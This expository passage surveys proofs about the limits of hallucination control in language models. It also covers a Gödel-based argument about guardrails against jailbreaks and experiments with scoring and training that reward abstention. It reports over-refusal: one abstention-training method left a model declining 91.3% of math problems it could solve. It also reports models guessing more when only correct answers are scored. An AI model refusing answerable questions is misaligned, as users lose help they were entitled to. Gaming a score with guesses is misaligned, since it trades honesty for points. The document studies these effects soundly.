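### An answer key built from the model's own answers

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, drop the assumption of calibration. They define a "formal world" in which a computable function f, meaning one that some program can calculate, gives the one correct answer to every possible question. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one question.

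Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method from set theory. List all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list all the questions. Then define f as follows:

- The correct answer to question 1 is anything except model 1's answer to it.
- The correct answer to question 2 is anything except model 2's answer to it.
- The same rule applies to every later question.

Each model on the list now gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question i is instead chosen to differ from the answers of models 1 to i, each model gets infinitely many questions wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that no training procedure can produce an error-free model for every computable f, and that hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world.

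The first conclusion is correct, but the second doesn't follow for ordinary facts. The proof builds f from the models' answers, whereas the capital of Australia doesn't depend on any model's answer. An error-free program may well exist for a particular f. For example, a calculator adds correctly, and a lookup table can answer any finite list of questions.

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error. Suppose question i is asked with probability 1/2ⁱ and a model gets every question after the twentieth wrong. It will err about once in a million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues more generally that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination negligible. This addresses the concern raised by the theorem for average use, but not for an adversary, who can ask the twenty-first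 question every time.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge two exceptions. Their main theorem assumes that a model learns only from examples of questions and answers, so it doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the correct answers from a database or another tool. The second exception is a model that never answers, and so never hallucinates.

A model with limited time can't list every string of 50 characters over a two-letter alphabet, because there are about 10¹⁵ of them, but it can truthfully say that the list is too long. Even with unlimited time, no program can decide in every case whether one formula follows from another in first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some" objects.

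### Confidence without evidence

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, studies how a model combines the knowledge of its internal parts. He asks for four properties at once:

- The parts report their knowledge truthfully.
- The combined answer has no more confidence than their knowledge supports.
- Every relevant part contributes.
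- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

He proves that no method of combining the reports can guarantee all four when the parts compete over a fact they all hold. For example, a model may know that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but not how the talks ended. "They agreed to cut tariffs by 15%" is satisfying but invented. "I have no information" leaves out what the model knows about the talks. It would be truthful to report the negotiations and admit that the outcome is unknown, but users may find that answer unsatisfying.

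Karpowicz proves related results for network parts that report probabilities and for a simplified transformer. Combining the outputs of several parts can produce excess confidence. Suppose two parts of a network each favour "Canberra" over "Sydney" by 4 to 1. A transformer adds their scores, which multiplies the odds to 16 to 1 and raises the probability of "Canberra" from 80% to 94%. This increase is justified only if the two parts have independent evidence.

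The word "hallucination" in the paper's title is misleading for a reader interested in accuracy. Karpowicz defines it as excess confidence and says his theorems don't prove any answer false. In the example, a correct answer of "Canberra" would show the same rise in confidence as an incorrect one. The amount of excess confidence also depends on how the analyst divides the network into parts, and a different accounting rule can remove the conflict.

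A more useful result in the paper gives conditions under which a program can check whether an answer follows from a given body of evidence. Like ARc's checks, this tests faithfulness to the evidence rather than accuracy.

### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US government's standards institute, NIST, used mathematical logic to study guardrails, the rules and filters that block unwanted uses of a model. NIST announced in June 2026 that his proof shows there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". If so, someone could always get around a filter against factual errors too.

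The proof in Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns true statements that a given set of rules can't prove. It considers statements of this form about a forbidden prompt x:

every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so with infinitely many forbidden prompts, most of them can't be output by any such program. Suppose a checker could prove this for some forbidden prompt x. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and output the x it refers to. This program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes few bits to write down, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. But the proof showed that no program that short outputs x, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't prove any such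 statement once n is large enough.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish the conclusion about guardrails. The unprovable statement concerns the length of programs, while a guardrail needs to determine whether a prompt is harmful. A filter that blocks every prompt can't prove the statement either, yet it lets no harmful prompt through.

Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, and he counts the checker's failure to prove it as satisfying the theorem, even though a checker should fail to prove a false statement.

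Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to recover when an attack succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on the proof, and the long record of successful jailbreaks is a better reason to follow it than Gödel's theorem.

### Scoring that stops rewarding guesses

A model can avoid most of these limits by abstaining. OpenAI describes a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know." It would be of little use for most questions. ARc, which has low recall, and filters that delete uncertain claims also give up correct answers to avoid false ones.

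Most tests of language models discourage this trade, because they give an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. Suppose instead that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining scores 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering, which is positive only if

p > L/(1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a 1-point penalty for wrong answers makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a 3-point penalty only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adapt to it, which they call an open rubric.

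A test of the idea on SimpleQA used a basic method of reducing errors, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The first two columns of figures show the results when the question didn't mention the scoring. The last shows the average score when it stated a penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Score with stated penalty, before and after |
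|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method greatly reduced errors for most of the models, but it would have lowered all four models' scores if only correct answers counted. Under the open rubric, all four scored higher with the method. When Kalai and colleagues raised the stated penalty to 3 or 9, every model without the method scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

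GPT-5-mini guessed far more often when told that only correct answers counted. Without a stated rule, it got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. With the rule, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The extra guesses produced almost ten wrong answers for every correct one.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state how serious an error would be. Very low error rates would also require extreme penalties. For answering to be worthwhile only above 99.99% confidence, a wrong answer would have to lose 9,999 points, and the model would have to estimate its confidence that precisely.

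### Training a model to abstain

Training can change incentives in the same way. In *TruthRL* (2026, first released in September 2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Their training method compares several replies to the same question. If none is correct, it favours abstaining over a wrong answer, and if one is correct, it favours that reply over abstaining.

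They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and varied the reward for abstaining. With retrieved documents, the results were:

| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right above which answering pays | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
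| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced correct ones by only 3.7 points. Raising it further to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct ones by 6.1. This second increase may still be worthwhile for medical advice, but probably not for trivia.

The model trained with a reward of 0 learned to abstain on most of the questions that almost no method answered correctly. It abstained on 84.5% of them and answered the other 15.5% incorrectly.

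The loss of correct answers was clearer when the models worked without retrieved documents. On average across four collections, training reduced Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% and its correct ones from 32.1% to 31.0%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and correct ones from 22.7% to 18.6%.

A model trained to abstain can learn to refuse questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it has repeatedly failed. After this training, Llama abstained on 91.3% of mathematics word problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before. The model trained with *TruthRL* solved 84.6%.

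These experiments used small models and questions with known answers, and language models judged the responses. They are good evidence that a simple reward can greatly reduce false answers with modest drawbacks, but an error rate of 19.4% is still far from a guarantee of accuracy.

### Which limits apply to which method

The computability results apply to formal verification. First-order logic is undecidable, so no solver can settle every question in it, which is a stronger limit than the long running times of network verifiers. Gödel's theorem implies that no consistent, checkable set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can prove every true statement about it. Both results limit how many true claims a checker can approve, but they don't force it to approve false ones, because it can return "unknown".

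The diagonal argument applies to adversarial training, since each round only adds more questions with correct answers. No number of rounds can prepare a model for every computable function f. This matters little in practice, because developers run out of time and correct labels long before they reach that limit.

The bounds on arbitrary facts apply to a calibrated model before any later training or checking, so they don't limit either method directly. But they do indicate what adversarial training can achieve. If a birthday is missing from the data, adversarial training can only teach the model to abstain or look it up.

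Karpowicz's theorems concern confidence, so they don't limit how well either method can prevent false statements. Vassilev's proof also doesn't establish a limit on adversarial training, although he is probably right that attackers will keep finding new prompts.
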